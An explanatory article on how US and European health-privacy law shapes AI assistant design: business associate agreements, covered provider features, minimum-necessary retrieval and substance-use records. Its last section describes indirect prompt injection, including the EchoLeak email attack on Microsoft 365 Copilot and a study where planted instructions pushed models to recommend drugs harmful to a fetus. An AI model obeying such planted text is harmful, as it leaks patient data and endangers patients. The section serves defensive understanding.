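# How health-data and medical-software rules shape the design of AI assistants

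## Which rules apply to an assistant that handles health data

An AI assistant in health care is software built around a large language model (a program trained on a very large body of text to produce text). It answers questions, drafts documents or takes actions for patients or clinicians. The hospital, clinic, insurer or software company that builds or offers the assistant is its deployer. Many deployers send text to a model provider, a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which runs the model and sends text back. When the text concerns a patient, privacy law limits what the deployer may send and what the provider may keep. If the assistant also advises on care, medical-device law may also apply.

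Doctors and patients already use such tools. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% of US physicians had at least one of 17 kinds of AI tool in their practice, up from 48% in 2024. The association's headline figure of 81% also includes physicians who were unsure which tools their practice offered. The share using AI to draft replies to patients' online portal messages rose from 9% in 2024 to 19% in 2026. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam surveyed 3,488 US adults in June 2026 for *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026) and found that 34% use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. A quarter of all adults use them to diagnose symptoms.

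A doctor's drafting tool usually falls under the federal medical-privacy rules, but a chatbot that a patient opens at home usually does not, even if both use the same model.

### The parts of an assistant

For example, a clinic in the United States might bill insurers electronically and give its patients an online portal. A patient writes, "I take sertraline [an antidepressant] and I am pregnant." The clinic's AI assistant looks up the patient's record and drafts a reply, which a nurse or doctor corrects and sends.

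The language model works from a prompt, which the surrounding software assembles for each request. The prompt contains the deployer's instructions, the patient's message, and any parts of the patient's record that the software has looked up (a step called retrieval). The model has no standing access to the record. It returns either a draft or a request to use a tool, which is another program that can, for example, search the record again or book an appointment. The software carries out the request and sends the result back to the model in a new prompt.

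| Part | What it does at the clinic | Where health data enters, rests or leaves |
|---|---|---|
| User interface | Shows the patient a message box and the nurse a draft | Data enters with the message and leaves with the reply |
| Retrieval | Finds the medication list, recent notes and test results | Data enters from the record; a search index may hold a second copy |
| Prompt | Joins instructions, message and record extracts | Data leaves the clinic when the software sends the prompt to an outside model provider |
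| Model | Produces the draft | Data passes through the provider's machines, and rests there if the provider stores prompts and answers |
| Tools | Book appointments, query other systems | Data leaves with any call to an outside service |
| Logs | Record requests, errors and drafts for repair and audit | Data rests, often with more than one company |

Although the patient typed only seven words, the prompt may hold years of notes. By the time the reply goes out, parts of it may have been copied to the portal, the search index, the model provider's storage and two or three sets of logs. Different companies keep those copies, and how American medical-privacy law applies depends on who holds the data.

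### HIPAA depends on who holds the data

Congress passed the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) in 1996 to address health insurance and to move the paperwork of American health care onto standard electronic forms. The Congressional Research Service's *The HIPAA Privacy Rule* (2026) describes privacy as "to some extent a second-order policy priority". Congress told the federal health department to write privacy standards if no privacy law passed in time, and the department issued them in 2000. The three main sets of HIPAA rules are now the Privacy Rule, which governs who may use and disclose health data; the Security Rule, which governs how organisations protect it in electronic form; and the Breach Notification Rule, which governs whom they must tell when that protection fails.

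HIPAA directly binds only three kinds of organisation, called covered entities: health plans, health care clearinghouses (firms that convert billing data between formats) and health care providers. HHS, the federal health department, counts providers such as doctors, clinics, psychologists and pharmacies as covered entities only if they send information electronically in one of the standard transactions, such as an insurance claim. The clinic in the example does, so it is a covered entity.

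What HIPAA protects is protected health information, or PHI. The definition comes in layers, which the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 160.103 Definitions* (2020) sets out:

- Health information is information about a person's past, present or future health, care or payment for care that a body on a fixed list has created or received. The list runs to providers, health plans, clearinghouses, public health authorities, employers, life insurers, and schools or universities.
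- It becomes individually identifiable if it identifies the person, or if there is a reasonable basis to believe that someone could use it to do so.
- Individually identifiable health information is PHI in any form, electronic, paper or spoken, with a few exclusions. One is the employment records that a covered entity keeps as an employer.

HIPAA defines "health information" as information created or received by certain kinds of organizations, such as health care providers and health plans. A company that offers a chatbot to the general public is not on that list. So if someone at home types a sentence about sertraline and pregnancy into the chatbot, HIPAA does not count it as health information, and therefore not as protected health information either.

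The rules also apply to a covered entity's business associates, which are outside companies that create, receive, maintain or transmit PHI on its behalf. A subcontractor that handles the PHI for one of these companies is a business associate too. Before sharing any PHI, the parties need a written contract, called a business associate agreement (BAA), that defines the contractor's work and requires it to follow the privacy and security rules. A model provider's BAA may not cover all of its products. HHS can also hold business associates directly liable for some violations, regardless of what the contract says.

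None of this depends on how sensitive the information is. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Privacy Rule's requirements are generally the same for all PHI, from flu jabs to HIV tests, with psychotherapy notes as an exception. Sensitivity also doesn't bring data under HIPAA. According to the answers in HHS's *Privacy Rule*, even genetic information is protected only when it is identifiable and a covered entity maintains it. The law firm BCLP points out that small practices that take no insurance, including some counsellors' practices, may never send a standard electronic transaction. A practice that never sends one is not a covered entity, and a company that handles its patients' data is not a business associate. A counsellor's cash-only practice could therefore run the same assistant as the clinic, on more intimate material, with no HIPAA duties.

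In commentary that Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Regulations* reprints, HHS explained that the HIPAA rules cover only the listed entities because its jurisdiction under the statute reached no further. It acknowledged that many other entities use identifiable health information.

Where the Privacy Rule applies, a covered entity may not use or disclose PHI unless the rule permits or requires it, or the patient has signed an authorisation. The permissions are broad, and the broadest covers treatment, payment and routine health care operations, so the clinic does not need a signature each time its assistant opens a record to answer a message.

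The rules are also changing. On November 19, 2026, HHS published amendments to the Privacy Rule meant to ease patients' access to their records and the coordination of care. They take effect on January 19, 2027, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*. The department's target for changes to the Security Rule is July 2027, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) suspects that only the less controversial proposals will survive.

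### The other bodies of law

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers all personal data, and Article 9 prohibits processing "special categories", including health data, unless a listed exception applies. The exceptions include explicit consent and the provision of health care by, or under the responsibility of, someone with a duty of professional secrecy. Whereas HIPAA applies only to certain holders of health data, the GDPR defines health data by what it reveals about a person's health, whoever holds it. The GDPR divides the organisations involved into controllers, which decide why and how to process the data, and processors, which act on a controller's instructions under a written contract. A processor resembles a business associate, and the contract resembles a BAA, but any organisation can be a controller. Britain kept the same scheme in its own law after leaving the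 EU.

In the United States, consumer-protection law and state law cover some health data that HIPAA does not. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive their customers. It did so against the online counselling company BetterHelp, alleging that the company had shared customers' mental-health information for advertising after promising to keep it confidential. Some states, including Washington, have passed laws specifically for consumer health data.

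States also regulate what a provider must tell patients about AI. Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (2026) found that US adults are unsure whether AI plays a part in their care and want to know. *Disclosure Without Control* (Ashoo, 2026) compares two state laws. California requires a notice on certain AI-generated messages to patients, but exempts messages that a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed. Texas requires disclosure whenever a provider uses an AI system in relation to a health care service or treatment, and the passage Ashoo quotes has no exemption for review. So if a nurse checks each draft, as at the example clinic, the message may be exempt from the notice in California but not in Texas. A company selling one product in both states will probably show the notice everywhere.

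Under medical-device law in both the United States and the European Union, software can be a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, even if it stores no patients' names. An assistant that tells a pregnant patient whether to stop taking an antidepressant is much more likely to qualify than one that only edits the wording of a reply.

### One sentence in three settings

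Suppose now that the same patient, with the same seven words, could be in any of three places.

The first is a hospital's portal assistant. The patient has logged in, so the message arrives attached to a name and a record number. The hospital bills electronically, which makes it a covered entity and the message protected health information (PHI) on arrival. If a software company runs the portal for the hospital, that company is a business associate; HHS (2016) gives a nearly identical example. If the software company passes the message to a model provider, the provider is a subcontractor handling PHI and so is also a business associate. HIPAA then binds all three organisations and requires two business associate agreements (BAAs), one between the hospital and the software company and one between the software company and the model provider. A hospital that buys access to the model directly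 needs its own BAA with the provider. State disclosure law also applies, and device law may apply, depending on what the assistant replies. HIPAA does not bind the patient, who may repeat the message to anyone.

Almost none of this applies to a consumer chatbot. Someone asking on their own behalf is not a covered entity, and the chatbot company is not working for one. As a contributor to MedCity News (2026) explains, this is probably why OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer BAAs to consumers. Consumers instead rely on the privacy policy and terms of service, backed by the FTC and state law. The same company may well serve the hospital too, in which case it would hold two copies of the sentence, one subject to HIPAA and one not. Users seem divided about this arrangement. Among people who use chatbots for health, Kikuchi and colleagues found that 29% were extremely or very comfortable sharing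 personal health information with one, while 26% were not too comfortable or not at all comfortable.

At a German clinic, the GDPR applies, not HIPAA. Information about a patient's medication or pregnancy is health data under Article 9. The clinic is the controller, and it can rely on the exception for health care because its staff owe professional secrecy. The software company is a processor, and a model provider working for that company is a further processor. Each must be under contract. If the provider's servers are in the United States, the GDPR's rules on sending data out of Europe also apply. Under section 203 of the German Criminal Code, a doctor who reveals a patient's secrets without authority commits a crime. Doctors may use outside service providers where the work requires it, but they must bind those providers to secrecy.

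The contrast with America is even clearer when the German patient types the same sentence into a consumer chatbot. It is still health data under Article 9 of the GDPR, but the chatbot company is now the controller. Because the company can't rely on a clinic's duty of care, it will most likely need the patient's explicit consent.

In the United States, a patient may ask the hospital to send their record to an app of their choosing. If the app is neither a covered entity nor a business associate, the HIPAA rules no longer protect that copy once the app has received it (HHS, *Does a HIPAA covered entity that fulfills an individual’s request to transmit*), though the hospital's own copy remains PHI.

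The deployer faces more risk when data moves in the other direction. The law professor Stacey Tovino imagines a physician who uses ChatGPT to summarise medical histories to save time on paperwork. If that physician's practice is a covered entity, the histories are already PHI, and pasting them into a consumer account gives them to a company that has no BAA with the practice. Physicians appear to recognise the difference. In the American Medical Association survey, 71% were somewhat or very concerned about patient privacy with AI tools from outside their institution, compared with 42% for tools the institution provided.

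## Sending patient data to a model provider

When the clinic's assistant sends a prompt to an outside model provider, the clinic discloses PHI. Before the assistant sends any real patient data, the provider must have a BAA with the clinic or with the software company that runs the assistant for it. Getting a BAA has become easy, since OpenAI and Anthropic both let eligible customers accept a standard one online. But each company's BAA covers only some of its products and features, and a developer who picks the most convenient features can easily choose ones that aren't covered.

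### Why the provider becomes a business associate

A model provider that deletes every prompt after replying is still a business associate, because receiving the prompt is enough to make it one under the definition that Bricker Graydon reprints.

HHS allows one narrow exception, for conduits such as the postal service. *Can a CSP be considered to be a “conduit”* (a CSP is a cloud service provider) limits the exception to companies that only transmit PHI and store it only as needed to transmit it. HHS wrote this guidance for cloud computing in general, not for language models, but a company that runs a patient's message through a model and returns a draft reply clearly does more than transmit it.

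According to HHS's *If a CSP stores only encrypted ePHI*, a cloud company that holds encrypted health data without the key is still a business associate, because it receives and maintains the data on a covered entity's behalf. It also has to follow the Security Rule, which encryption alone doesn't satisfy because it doesn't stop malware from corrupting the data or guarantee that a clinic can reach the data in an emergency. HHS lets the company and its customer divide the work. For example, the customer might control log-ins while the company protects the administrative tools that run its machines. If thieves take properly encrypted data without the key, the company doesn't have to report a breach to its customer. A model provider can rarely benefit from these allowances, because an ordinary language model works on readable text and the provider's machines must decrypt the prompt first.

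Oregon Health & Science University agreed to a $2.7 million settlement after federal investigators found that it had stored electronic protected health information on a Google-based cloud platform without a business associate agreement (BAA), according to HIPAA Journal. An ordinary service contract with the cloud company does not count as a BAA.

### What the agreement must contain

Section 164.504(e) of the HIPAA regulations, printed in HHS's *Uses and disclosures* (2018), sets the terms. HHS's *Sample Business Associate Agreement Provisions* (2013) condenses them into ten points. For a clinic and a model provider, the contract must:

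1. state how the provider may use and disclose PHI;
2. forbid any other use or disclosure, unless a law requires it;
3. require safeguards, including those of the Security Rule;
4. require the provider to report any use or disclosure outside the contract, including breaches;
5. require it to help when patients ask to see their records, correct them or learn who received them;
6. hold it to the Privacy Rule wherever it carries out one of the clinic's own duties;
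7. open its practices and records to HHS;
8. require it to return or destroy the PHI when the contract ends, if that is feasible;
9. require it to bind its subcontractors to the same restrictions;
10. let the clinic end the contract if the provider violates a material term.

The contract can't let the provider handle PHI in ways that the clinic itself could not lawfully do, with two exceptions. The provider may use PHI for its own "proper management and administration", and it may combine data from several clients to analyse their health care operations. The duty to return or destroy data also has an exception. If neither is feasible, the provider may keep the data, but the contract's protections continue to apply.

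Google Cloud's published business associate agreement (BAA), last modified on September 22, 2025, is one example of how a large provider fits these terms to data it does not routinely look at. Google agrees to document its disclosures of protected health information (PHI), but the customer has to work out whom a disclosure affected, because Google can't readily tell which patients appear in the customer's data. The agreement also serves as notice that outsiders regularly try and fail to break into Google's systems, so Google doesn't report each attempt.

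The same terms apply at every step down the chain, including between the model provider and any cloud company that hosts its machines and handles the PHI. The clinic doesn't need its own contract with companies further down. In commentary that Bricker Graydon reprints, HHS made the business associate that hires a subcontractor responsible for having a contract with it. If a company learns of a pattern of serious violations by the next one down, it must take reasonable steps to stop them and, if those fail, end the contract where feasible.

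The chain of agreements can fail when their terms don't match. For example, a clinic might forbid its software company to remove names from patient data and reuse the rest. The software company then needs its model provider to accept the same restriction. If the provider's standard BAA lacks it, the company would have to negotiate a custom agreement or find another provider, because customers can't edit the BAA they accept online (Anthropic's *HIPAA-ready Enterprise plans* states this explicitly). The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *Healthcare AI Deployment* (2026), advises health care organisations to map where data enters, is stored and leaves, then check that their BAAs explicitly permit access by every company on the map.

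### What a signed agreement covers

Google Cloud's agreement excludes "any Google product, service, or feature that is not a Covered Service", and the covered services are those Google lists on a web page. One version of OpenAI's healthcare addendum covers two named services and any others OpenAI explicitly identifies as eligible.

The lists change often. On January 8, 2026, OpenAI (2026) listed 21 eligible endpoints, the addresses to which a customer's software sends different kinds of requests. By late November, OpenAI's *HIPAA eligible products and functionality* listed 23.

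Coverage can also depend on the type of account, its settings, the date of the contract and the route to the model:

- OpenAI offers a BAA for ChatGPT for Healthcare but, as OpenAI notes on its help pages, not for ChatGPT Business.
- OpenAI's application programming interface (API), through which a deployer's software calls the model, normally qualifies only after OpenAI has put the account on a setting called Modified Retention.
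- A BAA that a customer signed for Anthropic's API before December 2, 2025 doesn't extend to Anthropic's Enterprise chat product. Anthropic also ties coverage of some API features, including web search, to versions of the BAA accepted after April 1, 2026.
- A clinic that calls Anthropic's Claude models through Anthropic's own API relies on Anthropic's BAA. If it calls them through Amazon Bedrock, it needs one with Amazon. A third route, Claude Platform on AWS, has no HIPAA arrangement at all, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*.

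The table compares the two companies' APIs as their documents stood in November 2026.

| Feature | OpenAI API | Anthropic API |
|---|---|---|
| Single request and reply | Covered | Covered |
| Files stored with the provider | Covered | Blocked |
| Batch jobs (many requests, processed later) | Covered | Blocked |
| Conversation held by the provider | "Threads" endpoints covered; "conversations" endpoint not listed | Blocked |
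| Connector to an outside service | Outside service's own data policies apply | Blocked |
| Live web search | Not covered; search of stored pages can be | Covered, except with an add-on called dynamic filtering |

Cloud platforms tend to list whole products instead. On September 2, 2026, Google Cloud's list included its entire generative AI platform, though Google tells customers to keep PHI out of pre-release features unless a feature's terms allow it. *HIPAA Eligible Services*, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) last updated on July 14, 2026, includes Bedrock and treats every generally available feature of a listed service as eligible unless AWS excludes it. A newly released Bedrock feature is therefore normally eligible, but a developer who wants to use a new feature of Anthropic's main API with PHI has to wait until Anthropic lists it.

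### Why providers exclude some features

Storage alone does not seem to explain the gaps in Anthropic's column. Uploaded files do stay until someone deletes them or they expire, batch jobs need storage while they wait, and code execution leaves data in a container, a temporary machine on which the model runs programs. But HIPAA lets a business associate store PHI, and OpenAI allows PHI on its file and batch endpoints "even if data is retained".

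Storage doesn't explain all of Anthropic's choices either. Its HIPAA arrangement relies on encryption, access controls and audit logs, and doesn't require immediate deletion. Yet Anthropic excludes several features that store nothing after the reply is sent, such as a tool that searches through the available tools. It also excludes hosted conversation threads, even though it holds them only in encrypted memory and deletes them within an hour of last use. Most likely, Anthropic lists a feature once it has put the systems behind it under its HIPAA safeguards, and the list reflects the company's engineering and caution more than any legal prohibition.

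Connectors send data to a company other than the model provider. Many use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to outside tools and data. OpenAI describes MCP servers as third-party services with their own retention policies. A model provider can't sign a BAA on behalf of a booking company or a document-storage service, so a clinic that sends PHI to either needs a separate agreement with it.

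Web search can leak data in a similar way, because the model writes the search query and may include details from the prompt. "Sertraline in pregnancy" identifies nobody, but a query that adds a rare diagnosis and a small town might. OpenAI's HIPAA-eligible ChatGPT workspaces address this by searching an index that OpenAI maintains, and they send no queries to outside search companies such as Bing.

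On the API, live search is not eligible for PHI. Developers can limit search to stored pages, and the BAA can then cover it if both the project and the organisation use zero data retention (ZDR). Under ZDR, OpenAI keeps no prompts or answers after replying, apart from stated exceptions. However, the preview version of the search tool ignores the stored-pages setting and behaves as if live access were on, so a developer could select that setting and still send queries to the live internet.

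Anthropic covers web search but blocks web fetch, which opens a particular page. It warns that website publishers may record the addresses requested. Google sells two kinds of search. Google Cloud's *Web Grounding for Enterprise* describes a version for regulated industries that logs no customer data but searches only part of what Google Search does. The ordinary version is broader and more up to date, but Google keeps its logs for up to three days.

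Code execution raises concerns about both storage and outside connections. The BAA for Anthropic's Enterprise chat covers running code but not the code's network access, and OpenAI makes the same distinction in ChatGPT. Without network access, code the model writes can't send patient data elsewhere.

Anthropic generally excludes beta features from its business associate agreement unless it lists them as eligible. Neither Anthropic nor Google explains why it excludes unfinished features, though a company would understandably hesitate to make legal promises about software it's still changing.

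### Where patient data may appear in a request

Even within a covered feature, some fields are off limits for patient data. Anthropic's structured outputs feature makes the model answer in a fixed format that other software can read reliably. The developer describes the format in a JSON schema, a template that names each field and may list its permitted values. Anthropic compiles the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that restricts what the model can write, and caches the grammar to avoid recompiling it for every request.

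Anthropic doesn't give that cache the same PHI protections as prompts and answers, so it forbids PHI in a schema's field names, permitted values and text patterns. A developer could easily break this rule by accident. Suppose the clinic's assistant has to record which of a patient's medicines a message is about. The natural design fills the list of permitted values with medicines from the patient's record, such as sertraline and folic acid, which puts patient data in the schema. A safer design permits only neutral labels such as "medicine 1" and "medicine 2", and explains in the message what each label means.

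Other providers have similar gaps in protection. Google Cloud tells customers to keep PHI out of labels and other metadata, which may end up in logs. OpenAI classes the schemas that customers send as system data, along with billing and usage records, so its promise to keep customer content in a chosen region doesn't apply to them. An engineer who pastes a failing prompt into a support ticket may also be sending a patient's message to the provider's support staff, and OpenAI tells customers not to include PHI in tickets.

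### Blocking uncovered features in software

Anthropic's API automatically rejects requests for most ineligible features from organisations with HIPAA support switched on. It returns a 400 error, the standard web code for an invalid request, and names the ineligible features. The error message is slightly misleading because it describes the features as unavailable "without Zero Data Retention", which might lead a developer to arrange ZDR. Anthropic explains that the remedy is to remove the features and try again.

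The API accepts some requests that include features Anthropic's HIPAA arrangement doesn't cover, so an accepted request isn't necessarily a covered one. For example, the API accepts requests that include the browser use tool, which lets the model operate a web browser on the deployer's own machines, but the arrangement doesn't cover that tool. It does cover the computer use tool, which also runs on the deployer's side.

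The check also depends on which account sends the request. Anthropic's BAA covers only the organisation that accepted it, so a programmer testing with a key from another account, where HIPAA support is off, will see no warning. The error is triggered by the features in a request, so it won't catch patient details in the wrong field.

In chat products, both companies rely more on default settings. OpenAI turns off some uncovered functions in its health care workspaces, including an improved memory that draws on past chats, but an administrator can turn them on for work without PHI. Staff then have to remember not to use those functions with PHI.

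### Redesigning the portal assistant

Suppose the clinic's developers built a first version of the assistant on Anthropic's API, using fictional patient data. They uploaded each patient's record as a file, had Anthropic store the conversation in a thread, and used an MCP connector to reach an outside company's booking system. When the clinic accepts the BAA and turns on HIPAA support, all three features stop working.

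The clinic can move the files to its own storage and use retrieval to put the relevant pages directly in the prompt. Anthropic's developer documentation marks PDFs sent this way as covered, but the list of covered features on its help pages doesn't mention PDFs. Anthropic treats the signed BAA as the final authority, so the clinic should check that agreement or send extracted text instead of PDFs.

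The developers can move the conversation to the clinic's database. The software then resends the earlier messages with each request, because the model retains nothing between requests. Prompt caching, which lets the provider reuse its processing of recent text, is covered and should make this cheaper. Anthropic's automatic tools for shortening long conversations are not covered, so the developers must write their own. For example, they could keep the last ten messages and have the model summarise the rest in an ordinary request.

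The connector becomes a tool that the clinic's own software runs when the model calls it, for example to find a free appointment next week. The request to Anthropic no longer includes the connector, but the booking company still receives patient data on the clinic's behalf, so the clinic still needs a BAA with that company.

The developers would have had less to change with OpenAI, whose list covers stored files, the older hosted threads, and vector stores (search indexes that find passages by meaning). They would still have had to avoid the newer "conversations" endpoint and deal with the connector. Because HIPAA is the same in both cases, much of the difference in design comes from the provider's list.

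On Anthropic's API, the redesign costs more in programming than in what the patient sees. The clinic has to build and maintain storage, search, conversation history and a link to each outside system, and it must secure the copies of patient data that it now keeps. It also loses some convenience. An overnight job that summarises a thousand records must run as a thousand ordinary requests, and calculations that need code must run on the clinic's machines. Someone also has to reread the lists whenever the developers add a feature. (Running an open-weight model on the clinic's own machines would avoid the provider's list altogether, at the price of running the model.)

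### Whether a signed BAA makes a product compliant

OpenAI tells customers that accepting its business associate agreement (BAA) does not by itself make an application HIPAA compliant. Google Cloud notes that HHS recognises no certification for HIPAA compliance, and under its BAA the customer is solely responsible for using the services lawfully. Software companies nevertheless often advertise a signed BAA as if it were enough for compliance.

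Sending patient data in a prompt without a business associate agreement (BAA) is itself a HIPAA violation, however secure the provider's systems are. By signing a BAA, the provider accepts limits on what it does with the data. It is also directly liable under HIPAA if it fails to protect electronic protected health information or to tell its customer about a breach.

But the deployer still has many responsibilities. HHS allows a covered entity to use a cloud service if it has a BAA and complies with the rest of the HIPAA rules, which includes analysing the risks to all the electronic PHI it handles. The clinic could have a valid BAA with Anthropic and still mishandle patient data if a developer tested a real patient's message in the Claude Console, Anthropic's website for developers. The clinic accepts the BAA in the Console, but the BAA doesn't cover patient data typed there.

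A hospital buying an assistant learns more by asking which features the product uses, and whether every company behind them has signed a business associate agreement (BAA), than by asking whether a BAA exists. If something goes wrong, investigators will look at who controlled the setting that failed. According to HHS, a cloud provider is not responsible for failures due solely to its customer's actions or inaction.

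## Limiting which records the assistant can read and pass on

A BAA allows the clinic to send patient data to the model provider, but not the whole chart every time. HIPAA's main limit on how much it can send is the minimum necessary standard, which requires anyone bound by it to "make reasonable efforts to limit protected health information to the minimum necessary" for the purpose, according to the text reprinted in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*. The standard binds business associates as well as covered entities, so a software company that assembles prompts for the clinic has the same duty.

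### Who is asking, and why

HHS's *Minimum Necessary Requirement* lists six situations in which the standard does not apply:

- disclosures to a health care provider, or requests by one, for treatment;
- disclosures to the patient;
- uses and disclosures that the patient has authorised;
- uses and disclosures needed to comply with HIPAA's administrative rules, such as those on standard transactions;
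- disclosures that HHS requires for enforcement;
- uses and disclosures that another law requires.

The treatment exception matters most to an assistant. It lets the clinic send a patient's whole record to a cardiologist at another hospital who asks for it to treat the patient. But it does not apply when a nurse at the clinic opens the same record to treat the same patient, because HIPAA calls that a use and not a disclosure. HHS's *Won't the HIPAA Privacy Rule's minimum necessary restrictions impede the delivery* states this distinction. The nurse usually still sees the whole record, because HHS lets a clinic adopt a policy giving clinical staff entire records for treatment, as long as the policy states this explicitly and includes a justification.

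To process a payment, a billing clerk might need the date of a visit, the diagnosis and procedure codes and the insurance details, but rarely the doctor's notes about the patient's marriage. So if the clerk and a nurse both type "summarise the March visit" into the assistant, the clinic's policy should have it retrieve different information for each of them.

The assistant also adds a disclosure that HHS did not have in mind when it wrote this guidance in 2002. To answer the nurse, the software sends part of the record to a model provider, which is not a health care provider. On a plain reading, the treatment exception doesn't cover that step, even when the nurse could lawfully read the whole record. It would be safer to assume that the standard limits the patient information in each prompt, although a clinic might argue that the model is only helping the nurse to treat someone.

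For routine disclosures, HHS doesn't expect anyone to review each prompt by hand. A clinic can write a standard protocol that sets what information each type of request needs, and software can apply it. Non-routine disclosures need individual review against written criteria. If staff can type anything into a text box, some of their requests will match no protocol. Developers can instead offer a fixed set of tasks, each with its own protocol, and send all other requests to a person.

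The clinic may sometimes rely on another party's judgment of what is necessary, such as a statement by a professional at a business associate that the request is the minimum. An engineer at the software company could make such a statement about the data a task needs. A language model's tool call for the full chart is not such a statement, and the clinic would be unwise to treat it as evidence of need.

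The limit on how much of a medical record may be used or shared remains vague. The National Committee on Vital and Health Statistics (NCVHS, 2016), which advises HHS on health data, asked the department for specific examples of when using or sharing an entire record is justified. It also recommended that organisations adopt written criteria and a body to oversee these decisions, and that the treatment exception remain unchanged. HHS's guidance page still lists its last review as 2013.

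The amendments that HHS published in November 2026 expand who can receive PHI. According to *HHS Just Halved the Wait for Your Medical Records* (Gayed, 2026), covered entities will be able to disclose PHI without the patient's authorisation to social services agencies, community organisations and similar bodies that coordinate an individual's care. An assistant could then lawfully help a care manager brief a housing agency, though the agency would probably not need the patient's test results. The compliance date is July 19, 2027.

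NCVHS (2026) summarised the proposal as allowing health plans to use PHI to coordinate care for individuals as well as whole populations. Davis Wright Tremaine thought in July that the final rule might also exempt some of those disclosures from the minimum necessary standard. A deployer building for an insurer should check whether the final text includes this exemption before loosening any filter.

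### Building the limits into retrieval

The regulations tell a covered entity to identify which people or classes of people need access, to which categories of PHI, and under what conditions. Most hospitals already have such a scheme in their record system. The assistant can inherit it if the software works in this order:

1. The nurse logs in, and the clinic's login system tells the assistant who they are and what role they hold.
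2. The nurse opens a patient's message. The software takes the record number from that message and fixes it for the session.
3. The software asks the record system which parts of this patient's record this user may see for this task.
4. Retrieval searches only those parts.
5. The software assembles the prompt and sends it.

Developers often take a shortcut at the third step by giving the assistant a single service account that can read every record and relying on it to show each user only what is appropriate. This in effect gives every user the same access as the most privileged one. It's safer to run each query with the user's own access rights, so that the record system refuses the clerk's request for a therapy note whether it comes from the clerk's screen or from the assistant. SMART on FHIR, a common standard for connecting apps to medical records, supports this with access tokens that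 can be limited to one patient and certain kinds of data, such as medication orders.

If one search index holds every patient's notes, the passage closest in meaning to "nausea on sertraline" may well come from another patient's chart. The software can remove other patients' passages after the search, but one bug in that filter can put them in the prompt. Giving each patient a separate partition, and searching only that partition, removes most of this risk. Permissions also change, so the software should check them with the record system at the time of the query. If it relies on permissions copied into the index last month, a nurse who has since moved to another department may still have access.

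Developers can also limit the data each tool returns and accepts. A tool that returns only current medicines, doses and start dates for the patient already on screen leaves the model very little choice about what to read, unlike a "get record" tool that accepts any patient's number and returns everything. Similarly, a booking tool might accept only a date, a clinic room and a visit length, with no free-text field into which the model could copy a diagnosis.

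It is easy to forget to restrict access to text the assistant has already written. If a doctor asks for a summary of the whole chart and the software saves it in a shared conversation, a clerk who opens the conversation can read information that the record system would have blocked them from seeing. A summary therefore needs at least the same restrictions as the records it draws on.

### Why an instruction is not an access control

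An access control determines whether data reaches a person or program at all. A developer could instead write in the prompt, "Do not reveal mental-health notes to billing staff," and the model will usually comply. But the notes have already gone into the prompt and to the model provider. Under the minimum necessary standard, they have been disclosed even if the answer never mentions them.

The instruction is also just text that the model weighs against the rest of the prompt. A clerk who asks why a claim mentions a longer appointment may get an answer that alludes to the therapy notes, even if no one is trying to extract them. A permission check gives the same result however the clerk words the question. Instructions are still useful for setting tone and for telling the model what to leave out of a reply, as long as no serious harm results when the model fails to follow them.

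### Substance-use treatment records

Some records carry restrictions that ordinary role-based access doesn't capture. The chief federal example is 42 CFR Part 2, which covers records from federally assisted programmes that treat substance-use disorders. It is meant to let people seek treatment without fearing that their records will be used against them. HHS's 2024 revision strengthened the provisions on consent, redisclosure and enforcement, as Mondaq's *Critical Deadline to Update Notices of Privacy Practices* explains. The revision applies mainly to the programmes, but some changes affect every covered entity because ordinary clinics often receive these records. All covered entities had to update their privacy notices by February 16, 2026, when the revised rule became enforceable.

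A patient can now sign one consent for all future treatment, payment and health care operations. A clinic that receives the records under such a consent may generally use them and pass them on as HIPAA allows, and under the revised rule it need not store them separately. But wherever the records go, nobody may use them in civil, criminal, administrative or legislative proceedings against the patient without the patient's specific consent or a court order. Some patients also sign narrower consents, such as one covering a single hospital and purpose. A programme's separately kept counselling notes need their own consent.

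Part 2 doesn't always require tagging, but a clinic can hardly follow it without tags. An assistant that gathers documents in response to a lawyer's request has to identify which pages came from a treatment programme. A workable tag records the source, the scope of the patient's consent, and whether the patient has withdrawn it. The software checks the tag before retrieval. It also copies the tag to every passage in the search index, because the index splits documents into paragraphs and a tag on the whole document would not identify the source of each one.

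Keyword filters are a poor way to identify Part 2 records. Doctors prescribe buprenorphine for pain as well as opioid addiction, so the drug's name alone doesn't show that a patient was treated for addiction. A family doctor's own note that a patient mentioned being in recovery is not a Part 2 record just because it concerns addiction. A filter that removes every mention of addiction would therefore hide much that Part 2 does not restrict, and it could miss a letter from a treatment programme that never uses the expected words.

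Filtering can also put patients at risk. For example, an assistant that can't see a patient's methadone entry may draft a reassuring reply about a sleeping pill, even though methadone can dangerously slow breathing when combined with some sedatives. When a filter removes anything relevant to medicines, the software should probably stop drafting and pass the message to a clinician who is allowed to see the full medication list.

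### Hostile text in messages and documents

Access checks rely on the assistant doing what its user asked. An attacker can sometimes redirect the assistant by planting instructions in text it will read, such as a referral letter, a web page or a patient's message. This technique is called indirect prompt injection. The model receives the planted instructions in the same prompt as the developer's and may follow them. For data to leak, the assistant needs access to private data and a way to send it out, such as an email tool, a web search or a link that the user's browser opens automatically.

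In 2025 researchers at the security company Aim Security found such a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, and named it EchoLeak. An attacker only had to send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, the system could retrieve the email and add it to the prompt, and the instructions could make Copilot put internal data into a web address that the browser then contacted. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers. A clinic that lets its assistant search incoming faxes and letters could face the same kind of attack, because outsiders write some of the text the assistant reads.

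Medical experiments on prompt injection have mostly measured bad advice rather than leaks of patient data. In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (2025), Lee and colleagues inserted hostile instructions into simulated conversations between patients and three small commercial models, across 12 clinical scenarios. The instructions pushed the models towards unsafe recommendations, including drugs known to harm a fetus, and succeeded at the decisive point in 102 of 108 conversations (94%). In a smaller trial, the attack also worked in most attempts on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, then leading models. Newer models may resist better, but the study gives little reason to rely on a model's resistance to protect patient privacy.

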